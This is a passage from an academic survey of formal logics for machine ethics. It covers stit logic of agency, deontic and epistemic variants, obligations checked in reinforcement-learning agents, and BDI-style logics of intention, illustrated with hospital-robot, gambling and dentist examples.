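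The deliberative operator also differs from a test of what would have happened otherwise. On h1 the nurse gives a tablet too, so the patient would have got one even if the robot had done nothing. The robot still sees to it that the patient gets a tablet, because the definition covers every history through the moment, including h4, where the nurse chooses differently.

Influence over other agents is harder to represent. Balbiani and colleagues prove that, with Chellas operators and at least two agents, "the nurse sees to it that the robot sees to it that A" is equivalent to "A is inevitable". Because the agents' choices are independent, the nurse's cell overlaps every one of the robot's cells. If the robot guarantees A throughout the nurse's cell, then all of the robot's options guarantee A, so A is inevitable. The nurse can therefore never deliberately see to it that the robot sees to something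 at the same moment.

The proof doesn't apply if the robot chooses after the nurse does, as it would when following an order. But if the robot could still disobey then, the nurse's cell contains histories where it does. By this standard, a commander whose pilots are free to refuse sees to it that they have orders to bomb the town, but doesn't see to it that they bomb it. Holding the commander responsible for the bombing requires a weaker relation than guaranteeing a result.

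### Refraining, and having been able to do otherwise

A rock on the ward doesn't give the patient a tablet, but it doesn't refrain from giving one either. Stit represents refraining by using the operator twice. The robot refrains from seeing to it that A when it sees to it that it does not see to it that A:

[r dstit: ¬[r dstit: A]]

Whether the robot sees to it that A is the same on every history in its cell, so the inner part is guaranteed whenever it is true. The outer operator adds that the inner part was not inevitable. The formula is therefore true exactly when the robot doesn't see to it that A but had an option by which it would have. On h3 and h4, the robot refrains from treating the patient. If it had been locked away and unable to treat the patient, it would have failed to do so without refraining.

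By the same reasoning, refraining from refraining is the same as doing. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) mentions that this equivalence fails in some stit logics if there are "busy choosers", who make infinitely many choices in a finite time. Software agents are not busy choosers, but the example explains why some versions of the logic limit the number of choices.

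"Could have done otherwise" has at least two meanings here. The robot on h1 could have avoided guaranteeing A by not giving its tablet. But it had no option that guaranteed A would be false, because the nurse might have treated the patient anyway. In symbols, with ◇ for "true on some history through this moment", ◇¬[r]A is true and ◇[r]¬A is false. If A is a harm, blaming someone for contributing to it seems to require only the first, while blaming them for not preventing it requires the second. A specification that requires only that the agent "had an alternative" doesn't settle which meaning applies.

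### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

Putting O in front of a stit formula does not correctly represent an agent's obligations. The resulting formula, O[a]A, means that it ought to be that agent a sees to it that A, which is different from saying that a ought to see to it that A. Horty (2001) uses a gambling case to show the difference in *Agency and deontic logic*.

An agent can gamble or refrain. The gambling cell contains two histories, with values of 10 and 0, and the agent has no control over which occurs. The refraining cell also contains two histories, each with a value of 5.

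To apply O, suppose the acceptable histories are the best ones. The only best history is the one worth 10, and the agent gambles in it, so "It ought to be that the agent gambles" is true. That is fine as a statement about which future would be best, but it is terrible advice, because the agent can't choose that history. If it gambles, it chooses a cell that also contains the history worth 0. Suppose the agent is instead a surgical robot, and 10 is a full cure, 0 is death on the operating table and 5 is a stable life on medication. The best history contains an operation, but that alone can't make it the robot's duty to operate.

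Horty compares options instead of histories. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, set out a version of his ordering as follows:

1. One option is at least as good as another when every history in it has at least as high a value as every history in the other.
2. It dominates the other if it is at least as good and the reverse is not true.
3. An option is optimal if no other option dominates it.
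4. The agent ought to see to it that A, written ⊙[a]A, when A is true on every history in every optimal option.

In the gambling case, refraining yields 5 and gambling yields either 10 or 0, so neither option dominates the other and both are optimal. "The agent gambles" is false in the refraining cell, so it isn't true that the agent ought to gamble. It isn't true that the agent ought to refrain either, because "the agent refrains" is false in the gambling cell. Both options are therefore permissible.

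If gambling instead yielded 10 or 5, it would dominate refraining and the agent ought to gamble.

The two readings also differ on winning. The agent wins on the best history, so it ought to be that the agent wins. But ⊙[a] applied to winning is false because in Horty's logic "ought" implies "can" and no option guarantees a win.

One could object that the ordering too often fails to rank options. For example, it does not rank a gamble that yields either a million or 4 above a certain 5, however likely the million is. Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues list optimistic and pessimistic alternatives in *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, which combines Horty's logic with rule-based duties in a knowledge-base system named IDP. An optimistic ordering that compares options by their best histories favors gambling, as the ought-to-be reading did, while a pessimistic one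 that compares their worst histories favors refraining. Making the answer depend on the odds requires adding probabilities, as *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) does.

The ordering can also fail to rank one option above another when it is clearly better. Suppose one option yields 10 if the nurse comes in and 4 if she doesn't, while another yields 9 and 3. The first is better whatever the nurse does, but it doesn't dominate by the definition above, because 4 is less than 9. Comparing the options separately for each thing the nurse might do ranks the first higher. This method still leaves the gambling case undecided, since gambling is better if the gamble succeeds and worse if it fails.

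A programmer should also make sure that an optimal option exists. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen allow only finitely many options at each moment. If an agent could name any whole number and receive that many points, no option would be optimal, because a larger number would always be better. Step 4 would then hold trivially for every A, and the agent would have an obligation to do everything.

Horty's operator partly fixes the pneumonia problem from the discussion of O, where a duty to treat a patient's pneumonia implied that the patient ought to have it. Adding the deliberative condition ¬□A to the obligation blocks this conclusion because the pneumonia is already inevitable. But the condition does not solve the other familiar problem with closure. If the robot ought to post a letter, it still follows that the robot ought to see to it that it posts or burns the letter, provided it could have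 done neither.

### Two hospital robots and four ethical codes

In 2005, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello encoded Horty's logic in Athena, an interactive system for building and checking proofs. They used natural deduction, in which a proof makes suppositions and later discharges them, much as mathematicians do. They intended the encoding for use in robots. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that a robot should perform only the actions it can prove permissible in a logic that people have selected. If the automated methods don't reach a verdict, the robot should stop and let human overseers resolve the question.

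Their example takes place in an intensive care unit in what was then the future, the year 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. R1 could end the life support so that the patient's organs go to five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. In the best outcome neither robot does this, and in the worst both do. The question for the system is which of four candidate codes lets it prove the best outcome:

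| Code | What the robots ought to see to | Best outcome provable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh, for R1 | R1: life support ends | No |
| Harsh, for both | The same, and R2: the drug is late | No |
| Humane, for R2 | R2: the drug is not late | No |
| Humane, for both | The same, and R1: life support does not end | Yes |

The humane code for R2 only fails because it places no duty on R1. When the humane code applies to both robots, the proof is that each ought to avoid its harmful action and each does what it ought to, which by definition results in the best outcome.

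In the middle step of this proof, Bringsjord and colleagues add the assumption that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations, in which an agent ought to see to it that it ought to see to something. They describe these as more demanding than ordinary obligations. In Horty's semantics, however, what an agent ought to do at a moment is the same on every history through that moment, so an ordinary obligation already implies a stringent one. The added assumption is therefore just that the robots do whatever they ought to do, so the proof shows that *obedient* robots with the full humane code produce the best outcome. Checking that a code has no gaps is useful, particularly for a code much longer than this one, but it doesn't establish whether the robots obey the code.

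Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that people will sometimes fail in their duties and the robots working with them have to cope. They illustrate it with a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963:

1. Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery.
2. It ought to be that if Jones performs it, he tells the patient that he is going to.
3. If Jones doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to.
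4. Jones doesn't perform it.

All four could easily be true together. But in the standard logic of O, (1) and (2) imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, while (3) and (4) imply that he ought not to. The logic rules out conflicting obligations, so four consistent statements produce a contradiction. A reasoning system that used this logic would fail in cases where somebody had done something wrong.

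### What provers for stit can do now

Lyon and van Berkel note that the 2005 system could verify proofs but had no search procedure guaranteed to terminate, didn't construct explicit proofs automatically, and gave no explanation when a search failed. Their earlier *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) provided a search that always terminates, but only for a single agent. The 2024 algorithm works for any finite number of agents and supports Horty's obligation operator.

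The algorithm takes a formula, supposes it false at some world, and adds whatever else would have to be true. Either every line of search ends in a contradiction, which gives a proof, or the search settles on a consistent model in which the formula is false. Lyon and van Berkel drop the numerical utilities and simply mark some of each agent's choice cells as optimal, at least one per agent. With that, the proof that "ought" implies "can" goes as follows:

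1. Suppose the robot ought to see to it that A but has no option that guarantees A.
2. At least one world is optimal for the robot. Call it z.
3. The robot's choice at z doesn't guarantee A, so there is a world u in the same cell where A is false.
4. If one world in a cell is optimal then they all are, so u is optimal.
5. The robot ought to see to it that A, so A is true at every optimal world, including u. This contradicts step 3.

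The search can also loop, creating new worlds that repeat earlier ones. The algorithm detects these loops and stops extending them, and Lyon and van Berkel prove that it terminates on every input.

They use it to check what an agent's duties are, whether a planned choice complies with them, and whether the agent can still fulfil all of them together. In one example, two cyclists, Jade and Kai, ride towards each other in Britain, where each ought to keep left. Neither can guarantee alone that they won't collide, but together they guarantee it if both keep left. To show that "Jade ought to keep left" doesn't imply "Jade keeps left", the algorithm would return a model in which she ought to keep left but rides on the right. The 2005 hospital proof assumed that agents don't violate their duties in this way.

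Model checking is easier than theorem proving. Lyon and van Berkel describe a model checker by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) that determines whether an obligation holds in a particular model. This suits an engineer who already has a model of the car or robot. A prover is for questions about all possible models, such as whether two rules can ever conflict. Lyon and van Berkel concede that logical methods may not be the best choice when a system has to decide in real time.

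### Which questions an algorithm can answer

Many stit logics are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine, for every formula, whether it is true in some model. The worst-case running time depends mostly on the number of agents and whether formulas can mention groups.

| Logic | Result |
| --- | --- |
| One agent, no time operators | Decidable; NP-complete |
| Several agents, individual operators only, no time operators | Decidable; NEXPTIME-complete |
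| Individual operators with time | Decidable; 2-EXPTIME-complete |
| Operators for arbitrary groups | Undecidable with more than three agents |

The results without time or groups come from Balbiani and colleagues. The one-agent logic is NP-complete, like ordinary propositional logic, where solvers often do well in practice. A NEXPTIME-complete problem is much harder, because even a machine that could guess correctly would need time exponential in the length of the formula. Rong and Ding report the 2-EXPTIME result, which means time of the order of 2 to the power of 2 to the power of the formula's length. They also prove that the logic stays decidable when obligations for each agent and an operator for all the agents acting together are added.

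Adding time complicates the logic, but allows it to express duties that most real codes contain. Rong and Ding give the example of a borrower who has to pay interest every year until repaying the loan. Expressing this duty requires an "until" operator. They also represent legal powers, such as an owner's power to give someone a phone and so end that person's duty not to sell it. Agents' duties at a moment are already fixed at that moment, so the owner's choice can only change duties from the next moment on.

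Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008) proved that group stit is undecidable. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) reports this result and also notes that some formulas of the logic are true only in infinite models. Its remedy is to put a fixed limit on how many actions each agent has, which allows group stit to be translated into a logic in which every satisfiable formula has a finite model. A hospital robot with a list of forty actions meets this condition, so undecidability is less of a threat to machine ethics than it sounds. Representing the double dose on the ward requires a group operator, but only for two agents with two options each.

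### Other ways to represent action

Stit logic has no names for actions. If the nurse can muffle a patient's calls by shutting the window or by turning up the radio, "the nurse sees to it that nobody hears the calls" may be true whichever the nurse does. A rule against switching off ventilators therefore has to be written as a rule against seeing to it that a ventilator is off.

Dynamic logic does name actions, and treats them as analogous to computer programs. *Action Theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) attributes much of computer science's interest in actions to this analogy. The formula [give]A means that A holds after every way of carrying out the action "give". Actions can be combined into sequences and repetitions, which is convenient for a planner. But in basic dynamic logic, the formula only describes what would follow *if* someone gave the tablet, not whether anyone did.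 Dynamic logic also has no easy way to express that an agent has *some* way to achieve A, which is written ◇[r]A in stit. Rong and Ding find that the dynamic logics others have used for legal powers either can't generalise over actions like this or have to list the actions of one particular model.

The event calculus describes a timeline, using predicates for which events happen when, which conditions they start or end, and which conditions hold at a given time. A condition persists until some event ends it. If a robot gives a patient a sedative at two o'clock and sedatives cause drowsiness, the program can derive that the patient is still drowsy at ten past, without a separate premise for each minute. However, a timeline records only what happened, so a programmer has to supply the robot's alternatives as further timelines. The deontic cognitive event calculus that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord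 use for double effect adds modal operators to the event calculus.

The simplest representation is a plain predicate such as does(robot, give_tablet, 14:00). Log files contain this kind of record, and it may be nearly enough for accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense. But the predicate has no built-in consequences, so a program can't derive from it that the patient got a tablet unless someone writes a rule for that.

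| Representation | "The robot gives the tablet" | Good for | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stit | [r] patient has tablet | Alternatives, duties, several agents | Names of actions |
| Dynamic logic | [give] patient has tablet (effect only) | Plans and sequences | Whether anyone did it |
| Event calculus | The event "robot gives tablet" happens at 14:00 | Delayed and lasting effects | Alternatives |
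| "Does" predicate | does(robot, give_tablet, 14:00) | Logs | Effects and alternatives |

Named actions and choice cells can work together. A robot with a simulator can run each of its named actions against everything the other agents might do and collect the resulting timelines. The timelines that share one of the robot's actions form a choice cell. To find out whether the robot would see to it that A by taking that action, the program checks whether A is true on every timeline in the cell. For the deliberative version, it also checks whether A is false on at least one timeline in the whole collection. For a small finite set of actions, a loop can do this without a theorem prover, although the answers are only as complete as the simulator's list of possibilities.

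### The sleepwalker and the vase

The truth conditions of the deliberative stit ("sees to it that") operator refer only to histories and choice cells, so an agent can satisfy them without deliberating. Suppose a sleepwalker turns left at the end of a hallway and knocks a vase off its stand. If the vase breaks on every history where he turns left and survives on some history where he turns right, then he deliberatively sees to it that the vase is broken, even if he doesn't know about the vase or want it broken.

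A defender of stit might answer that a sleepwalker doesn't choose anything, so the model should put all of his histories in one cell. The operator would then give the right result, but the modeller would have to decide beforehand who can choose, and the logic doesn't help with that. This change also doesn't help with a man who is awake and chooses to turn left while carrying a large box, but never sees the vase he breaks. He satisfies the same formula as someone who smashes the vase out of spite.

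The trolley cases have the same problem even when the agent knows everything. A bystander who throws the switch guarantees both that the five live and that the trolley hits the one. Stit attributes both results to her in the same way, even in the loop case, where the five survive only because the trolley hits the one. Any stit formula about these results also has the same truth value whether she threw the switch to save the five or to kill an enemy.

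## Adding knowledge, belief and chance to choice

The man carrying the box doesn't know the vase is there, unlike someone who smashes a vase out of spite. Epistemic stit adds an operator for knowledge, and later versions add probabilities for agents who have to act on what they merely believe.

### Doing something knowingly

A situation is a moment together with one history through it. Epistemic stit links each situation to every situation the agent can't tell apart from it. "The agent knows that A", written KA, is true when A holds in all the linked situations. "The agent knowingly sees to it that A" is written K[r]A. It requires the agent's choice to guarantee A at the actual moment and at every other moment where, for all the agent knows, it might be.

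The man with the box can't tell whether there is a vase at the end of the hallway. Turning left is certain to break the vase if there is one, and breaks nothing if there isn't. He therefore knowingly turns left but unknowingly breaks the vase. Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, gives a more serious example. A traveller who has no idea that he has a fatal contagious disease sits down next to someone on a train and infects him. The traveller could have sat elsewhere, so the deliberative stit operator applies to his spreading the disease, but Broersen denies that he spread it voluntarily.

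The models usually meet two conditions. First, an agent can't distinguish between histories in its own choice cell, so it never knows more about what happens next than its own action guarantees. In particular, it can't know what other agents are choosing at the same moment. Second, moments that the agent can't tell apart must offer it matching options, since otherwise it could tell them apart by their options.

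The order of the operators matters when a program assesses what an agent could have done. Someone standing at a locked door with a keypad knows that some code would open it, so K◇[r]A is true, where A is "the door is open". But they could not enter any code knowing that it would open the door, so ◇K[r]A is false. A program that blamed them for not opening the door would be using the first formula when it should use the second.

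### Betting on a hidden coin

Horty's obligation operator does not depend on what the agent knows, and he devised three betting cases to show the problems this causes. In each case, someone puts a coin on a table, heads or tails up, and hides it. The agent can bet heads, bet tails or refrain. A correct bet wins €10 and a wrong one wins nothing. The cases differ only in what the agent gets for refraining.

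If refraining pays €5, the best option is to bet heads when the coin is heads up and tails when it is tails up. Either way the agent ought to gamble, and it knows this, because the claim is true in every situation it can't rule out. But it doesn't know which bet to make, and a wrong one would cost it the €5 it was sure to get by refraining.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen keep Horty's operator as an *objective* ought and add a *subjective* one, which compares options across all the moments that the agent can't tell apart. One option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well at each of these moments. The agent subjectively ought to see to whatever every undominated option guarantees at all of them. The results are:

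| Refraining pays | Objectively optimal | Subjectively optimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €5 | The correct bet | All three options |
| €10 | The correct bet, or refraining | Refraining |
| €0 | The correct bet | Either bet |

When refraining pays €10, the agent has no objective duty to refrain, because a correct bet would do just as well. Subjectively it ought to refrain, since this wins €10 for certain. When refraining pays nothing, the agent objectively ought to win, but it has no way of knowingly winning. It has no subjective duty to win, because neither bet wins whichever side is up. (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen also list refraining as subjectively optimal in this case, but by their definition both bets dominate it. Betting can't do worse than nothing and might do better.)

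An agent can therefore act on a subjective ought. If an agent subjectively ought to see to something, it knows that it ought to, and it has an option by which it would knowingly do so. An agent that objectively ought to see to something may lack that knowledge, such an option, or both.

Horty instead solves the puzzles by giving actions types, such as "bet heads", that stay the same from one moment to another. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that his constraints prevent agents from knowing which action they are performing. They also object that nobody knows whether his logic has a finite set of axioms if the language can name the types. This uncertainty matters more to someone writing a theorem prover than to someone checking one robot's options.

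### Grades of guilty mind

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind as well as a guilty act, and American law grades the guilty mind from purpose down to strict liability, where the state of mind is irrelevant. Broersen gives each grade except purpose a type of obligation, and the grades differ in what counts as breaching it. The logic is a version of stit in which actions take effect at the next moment. It has a special sentence V, for "there has been a violation", and each obligation has the form

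□(*breach* → [r]V)

which means that if the agent meets the condition for a breach, it inevitably sees to a violation. In the train case, let H be "the passenger stays healthy":

| Grade | Legal test | Condition for a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The harm is the actor's "conscious object" | Not formalised |
| Knowledge | The actor is certain the harm will result | K[r]¬H |
| Recklessness | The actor is aware of the circumstances and goes ahead anyway | ¬K[r]H |
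| Negligence | The actor is unaware, but a reasonable person would not be | ¬[r]H, or more leniently [r]¬H |
| Strict liability | None | The same as for negligence |

The formula for knowledge fits the legal test well. It applies to a traveller who knows he is infecting the passenger, but not to one who is unaware of it.

The formula for recklessness, ¬K[r]H, is too broad. The traveller who has no idea that he is ill meets it, because he doesn't *knowingly* keep the passenger healthy, but the legal test requires awareness. Anybody who meets the strict-liability condition ¬[r]H also meets ¬K[r]H, because nobody can knowingly guarantee something without guaranteeing it. Recklessness therefore covers more people than strict liability, when it should cover fewer.

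Broersen also defines a condition between recklessness and knowledge, K¬[r]H, which applies to an agent who knows that its action doesn't guarantee the passenger's health. This is closer to the legal test, but it excludes a traveller who is still waiting for his test results. He may turn out to be well, in which case there was never any risk, so he doesn't *know* that he is running one. We want to ask how likely he thought it was that he was infected, but the operator K can't express this, because it treats a one-in-two chance and a one-in-a-million chance alike, as possibilities he hasn't ruled out.

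Broersen uses the same formulas for negligence and strict liability because he thinks they differ only in that people can argue about what a normal person would have foreseen. A program that had to tell them apart would need a second set of links, for the situations that a reasonable person in the agent's position couldn't rule out.

Broersen leaves purpose to future work because the logic doesn't represent goals or intentions. Knowledge can't replace them, because the bystander at the trolley switch knowingly brings about both the rescue and the death, while an operator for purpose would have to apply only to the one she intends. Purpose also isn't just knowledge with an extra condition. A sniper who fires from so far away that he will probably miss doesn't see to it that his target dies, knowingly or otherwise, but if he hits, he has killed on purpose. *Making a Start with the stit Logic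 Analysis of Intentional Action* (2011) addresses intention separately, and *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) combines operators for intention with those for knowledge, belief and obligation.

### When a probability changes the duty

Knowledge is also the wrong notion for an agent with a false belief. Alfred thinks his wife's medicine is poison, but he can't *know* this, because it is false. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* gives each agent a probability function and adds a third ought, which depends on expected value.

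Its example comes from the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has eaten recently. The patient had a full meal an hour before admission, but because of a mistake in the chart, the anaesthetist thinks the patient probably hasn't eaten. The values are:

| | Patient hasn't eaten | Patient has eaten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Give the anaesthetic** | 1 | −1 |
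| **Withhold it** | 0 | 0 |

The anaesthetist assigns a probability of 0.1 to the patient having eaten. Giving the drug then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and withholding it has 0. So relative to her beliefs she ought to give it, but objectively she ought to withhold it, because the patient has in fact eaten. The subjective ought favours neither option, since giving the drug is better in one of the situations she can't rule out and worse in the other. A reasoner that reported only "she did what she ought not to have done" would leave out her excuse.

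If she assigns probability p to the patient having eaten, giving the drug has an expected value of 1 − 2p, so her duty switches from giving it to withholding it at p = 0.5. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the expected value falls from 0.8 to −0.2, and she ought to withhold the drug even though only her belief has changed.

A threshold of one half is far too high for a drug that might kill the patient. It results from the assigned values, which make a death only as bad as a successful preparation for surgery is good. If death has a value of −100 instead, giving the drug is worth 1 − 101p, and she ought to withhold it once p exceeds about 0.01. At the original probability of 0.1, she now ought to withhold the drug rather than give it.

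The logic also lets the probabilities depend on what the agent does, which can produce strange duties. In a variation on the example, if the patient hasn't eaten, giving the drug is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1; otherwise, both are worth 0. Suppose the probability that the patient hasn't eaten is 0.1 in the situations where she gives the drug and 0.9 in those where she withholds it. The expected value is then 0.2 for giving it and 0.9 for withholding it, so relative to her beliefs she ought to withhold it, even though giving it is never worse. Her choice can't affect what the patient ate earlier, so a builder should normally require these two probabilities to be equal.

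### Obligations of reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from experience which actions earn it the most reward. The usual model of its task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for entering each state. A *policy* picks an action for every state.

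Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turn such a process into a stit tree. Each visit to a state becomes a moment, each action becomes a choice cell, and the value of a history is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent ought to see to a result if every option with the highest expected value guarantees it. A *strategic* ought concerns what the agent would guarantee by following its best policy forever. The result can be probabilistic, as in "with a probability of at least 0.75, the drone never enters the playground".

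To check a strategic obligation, their program finds the best policy, deletes every transition that the policy wouldn't use, and passes the rest to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems. If several policies tie for best, the program keeps only one. The logic's definition requires every best policy to guarantee the result, so the program can report an obligation that doesn't hold.

In their main example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds, and each move goes in the intended direction only 70% of the time. The drone gets 10 points at the hospital and loses a point everywhere else, so its best policy is the shortest route, which almost always crosses a children's playground. By the definition, the drone has no duty to avoid the playground and even ought to see to it that it probably enters the playground. A checker like this can reveal that a reward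 function has produced the wrong duties, but someone must already know the right ones.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore also treat an obligation as a constraint written by the designers, and adjust the policy until it complies. When the probability of compliance is below the threshold, each adjustment raises it, and when it is above, each adjustment raises the expected reward. They tested their methods in three domains:

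| Domain | Obligation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone in high winds | Avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75 | Expected reward fell from 142 to about 120, and compliance hovered around the threshold |
| 24 random grids, with rewards unknown at the start | Avoid coins worth 5 points with a probability above 0.75 | Average compliance rose, then levelled off below the threshold |
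| Balancing a pole on a cart, with 50,000 states | 20 formulas, checked but not enforced | The reported checks of obligations took 21 to 25 seconds each |

During training in the grids, a "shield" blocked any action that would have broken the obligation. When the agents trained with the shield for reward alone, their probability of complying without it fell below 0.2 on average. They had never learned to avoid the coins, so the shield would have to stay on after training.

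The checker can also handle duties that arise from failure, the kind that caused a contradiction in the case of Jones and the surgery. If the reward at a checkpoint is high, the drone ought to move there. If the wind blows it north instead, it ought to go back to the start and try again. The two duties apply at different moments, so they don't conflict.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from a policy that meets the constraint and go through the states one by one. At each state they consider only actions that keep the probability of compliance high enough, and switch to the one with the highest expected reward if it improves the policy. They prove that this process ends with a compliant policy that no single permitted switch can improve, though it may be far from the best one. In a six-state model of a robot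 on a grid, the process stopped at a policy worth 26.03, while the best compliant policy was worth 78.71. Occasional random choices helped it move past such policies, but with a stricter constraint, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

### Supplying the probabilities and values

To use an expected-value stit logic, a builder needs a probability and a value for every history. The anaesthetist has only four histories, but a robot that makes ten yes-or-no choices in a row has at least 1,024. A Markov decision process saves the builder from listing them, because a program can calculate each history's probability from the transitions and its value from the rewards.

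This saving limits what the values can express. If each step reduces the weight of a reward by a tenth, a harm fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its full size. A separate constraint on the probability of the harm avoids this because it doesn't discount. The policies in these experiments also depend only on the current state. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried allowing the drone over the playground if it visited a checkpoint for a safety inspection. But the state didn't record whether the drone had been inspected, so the drone couldn't change its route afterwards, and the policy that sent it to the checkpoint earned less than 40. To include duties that depend on the past, such as keeping a promise, a builder has to put the relevant history into the state.

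Someone also has to choose the probability thresholds. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas recommend a risk analysis that reflects how much risk the people affected would accept. Makarova and Abbas add that engineers often derive such numbers from the failure rates of components. A hospital can use failure rates to estimate how often a drone will stray over a playground, but not to decide how often that is permissible.

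The values are harder to justify. Makarova and Abbas suspect that for some norms, no assignment of rewards to single states would make the best policy comply. The builder would then have to value whole histories, using a rule, probably written in logic, to determine which are best. But a builder who has that rule can apply it directly, so the values would be unnecessary. Makarova and Abbas recognise that this circularity goes against the basic premise of stit obligations, that duties are derived from values. Lyon and van Berkel's logic avoids the problem by marking choices as optimal without any numbers, but somebody then has to decide in advance whether the anaesthetist's 10% risk is worth taking.

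## Representing intention without including side effects

An operator for intention must distinguish what the bystander at the trolley switch is trying to do from what she merely knows will happen. Two of the best-known logics of intention start from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who asked what intentions do for an agent that beliefs and desires don't.

### What intentions do

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans that the agent has committed to but not yet fully worked out. They have three main roles, which the hospital robot with a blood delivery at three o'clock can illustrate:

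- **Settling what to do.** The robot stops weighing up whether to make the delivery, and doesn't reopen the question without a good reason.
- **Filtering later options.** It turns down jobs that would make it late.
- **Calling for means.** It has to work out how to collect the blood and which lift to take.

A desire does none of this. A doctor can want to be in two places at three o'clock, but she can't sensibly intend to be in both.

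We can also use the roles to tell what someone intends. Bratman applies them to the two bombers. Suppose each is considering a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the children. The terror bomber has to reject it because it would ruin his plan, while the tactical bomber's plan would work just as well with the children gone.

### Intention as a goal that persists

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned Bratman's account into a logic in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). They define intention in terms of belief and goal, rather than giving it a basic operator of its own. Each possible world is a single course of events. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it thinks possible, and has as a goal whatever is true in all the worlds it has chosen. A condition called *realism* requires the chosen worlds to be among those the agent thinks possible.

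As Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out the definition, an agent has a *persistent goal* that A when three things are true:

1. In every chosen world, A is false now but true later.
2. The agent believes that A is false now.
3. The agent won't give up the goal in (1) until it believes either that A is true or that A never will be.

An intention to perform an action is a persistent goal to have performed the action just after believing that one was about to. An example from Roderick Chisholm shows why the belief matters. A man sets out to kill his uncle and drives so nervously that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew has killed his uncle but hasn't carried out his intention, because he didn't believe he was about to kill him. An intention to bring about a state of affairs is less strict. The agent has to believe beforehand that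 something it is about to do will bring the state about, and it must not have ruled out the way this actually happens.

The test case for all of these logics is a visit to the dentist. A patient intends to have a tooth filled and is sure that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend to be in pain. The pain clearly doesn't play the roles Bratman gives to intentions, since she isn't looking for ways to make the filling hurt and her plan gives her no reason to refuse an anaesthetic. Under realism, however, every world she has chosen is one she thinks possible, and the filling hurts in all of those, so pain is one of her goals. The *side-effect problem* is how to keep such foreseen results out of an agent's intentions.

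Cohen and Levesque accept that pain is a goal but deny that it has to be a persistent one. If the patient hears about a painless drill, she will drop the goal without believing that she is in pain or that she never will be, so the third condition for persistence fails.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this only works if she does change her mind. If she expects the pain until the dentist has finished, she keeps the goal until she believes she is in pain, so all three conditions hold and pain is a persistent goal. Whether she has that goal this morning therefore depends on whether anyone mentions the drill this afternoon, so the definition doesn't help a reasoner that must reach a verdict before the act. Creel notes that an agent can also be wrong about its own commitments, because it need not be aware of the third condition. He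 adds that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for agent designers, not as a logic for agents to reason with.

Munindar Singh found other odd results, which Creel tries to repair. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal forever. It follows that a persistent goal will come true if the agent never comes to think it impossible and has no false beliefs about whether it has come true. Singh imagines a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Under those conditions, the logic implies that Kohl will get there even if nobody tries to bring it about. Singh also showed that an agent can't intend to repeat what it has just done, because the second condition requires it to believe that it hasn't just done it. By this definition, a farmer who raised alfalfa last season couldn't intend to raise it again. Creel's solution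 is to include the expected outcome in the intention, so that the farmer intends to produce this season's crop.

### Separate worlds for beliefs, goals and intentions

Rao and Georgeff give intention its own operator. They model each possible world as a branching tree of events. Branches within a tree represent the agent's choices, and multiple trees represent its uncertainty about the facts. Each branch also records whether an attempted action succeeds or fails, so an agent that intends to act is committed only to trying.

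The agent has three sets of these trees, for beliefs, goals and intentions. It intends whatever is true in all of its intention worlds, and the other two operators work the same way. A condition called *strong realism* connects the sets:

- For every belief world, there is a goal world that one can get from it by pruning branches.
- For every goal world, there is an intention world that one can get from it by pruning further.

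If the agent intends that some result be *possible*, meaning true on at least one branch, it must therefore also believe that the result is possible. But there can also be goal and intention worlds that don't come from pruning any belief world, and these solve the dentist case. In the patient's belief worlds, every branch with a filling also has pain. One of her intention worlds is a pruned belief world, with a filling and pain. Another, which matches none of her belief worlds, has a filling without pain. She intends the filling because it is in both intention worlds, but she doesn't intend the pain because it is in only one, however firmly and for however long she expects it.

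Under Cohen and Levesque's realism, anything an agent believes is inevitable is automatically one of its goals. For example, an agent that believes the earth is inevitably round must have that as a goal. Strong realism also avoids this result.

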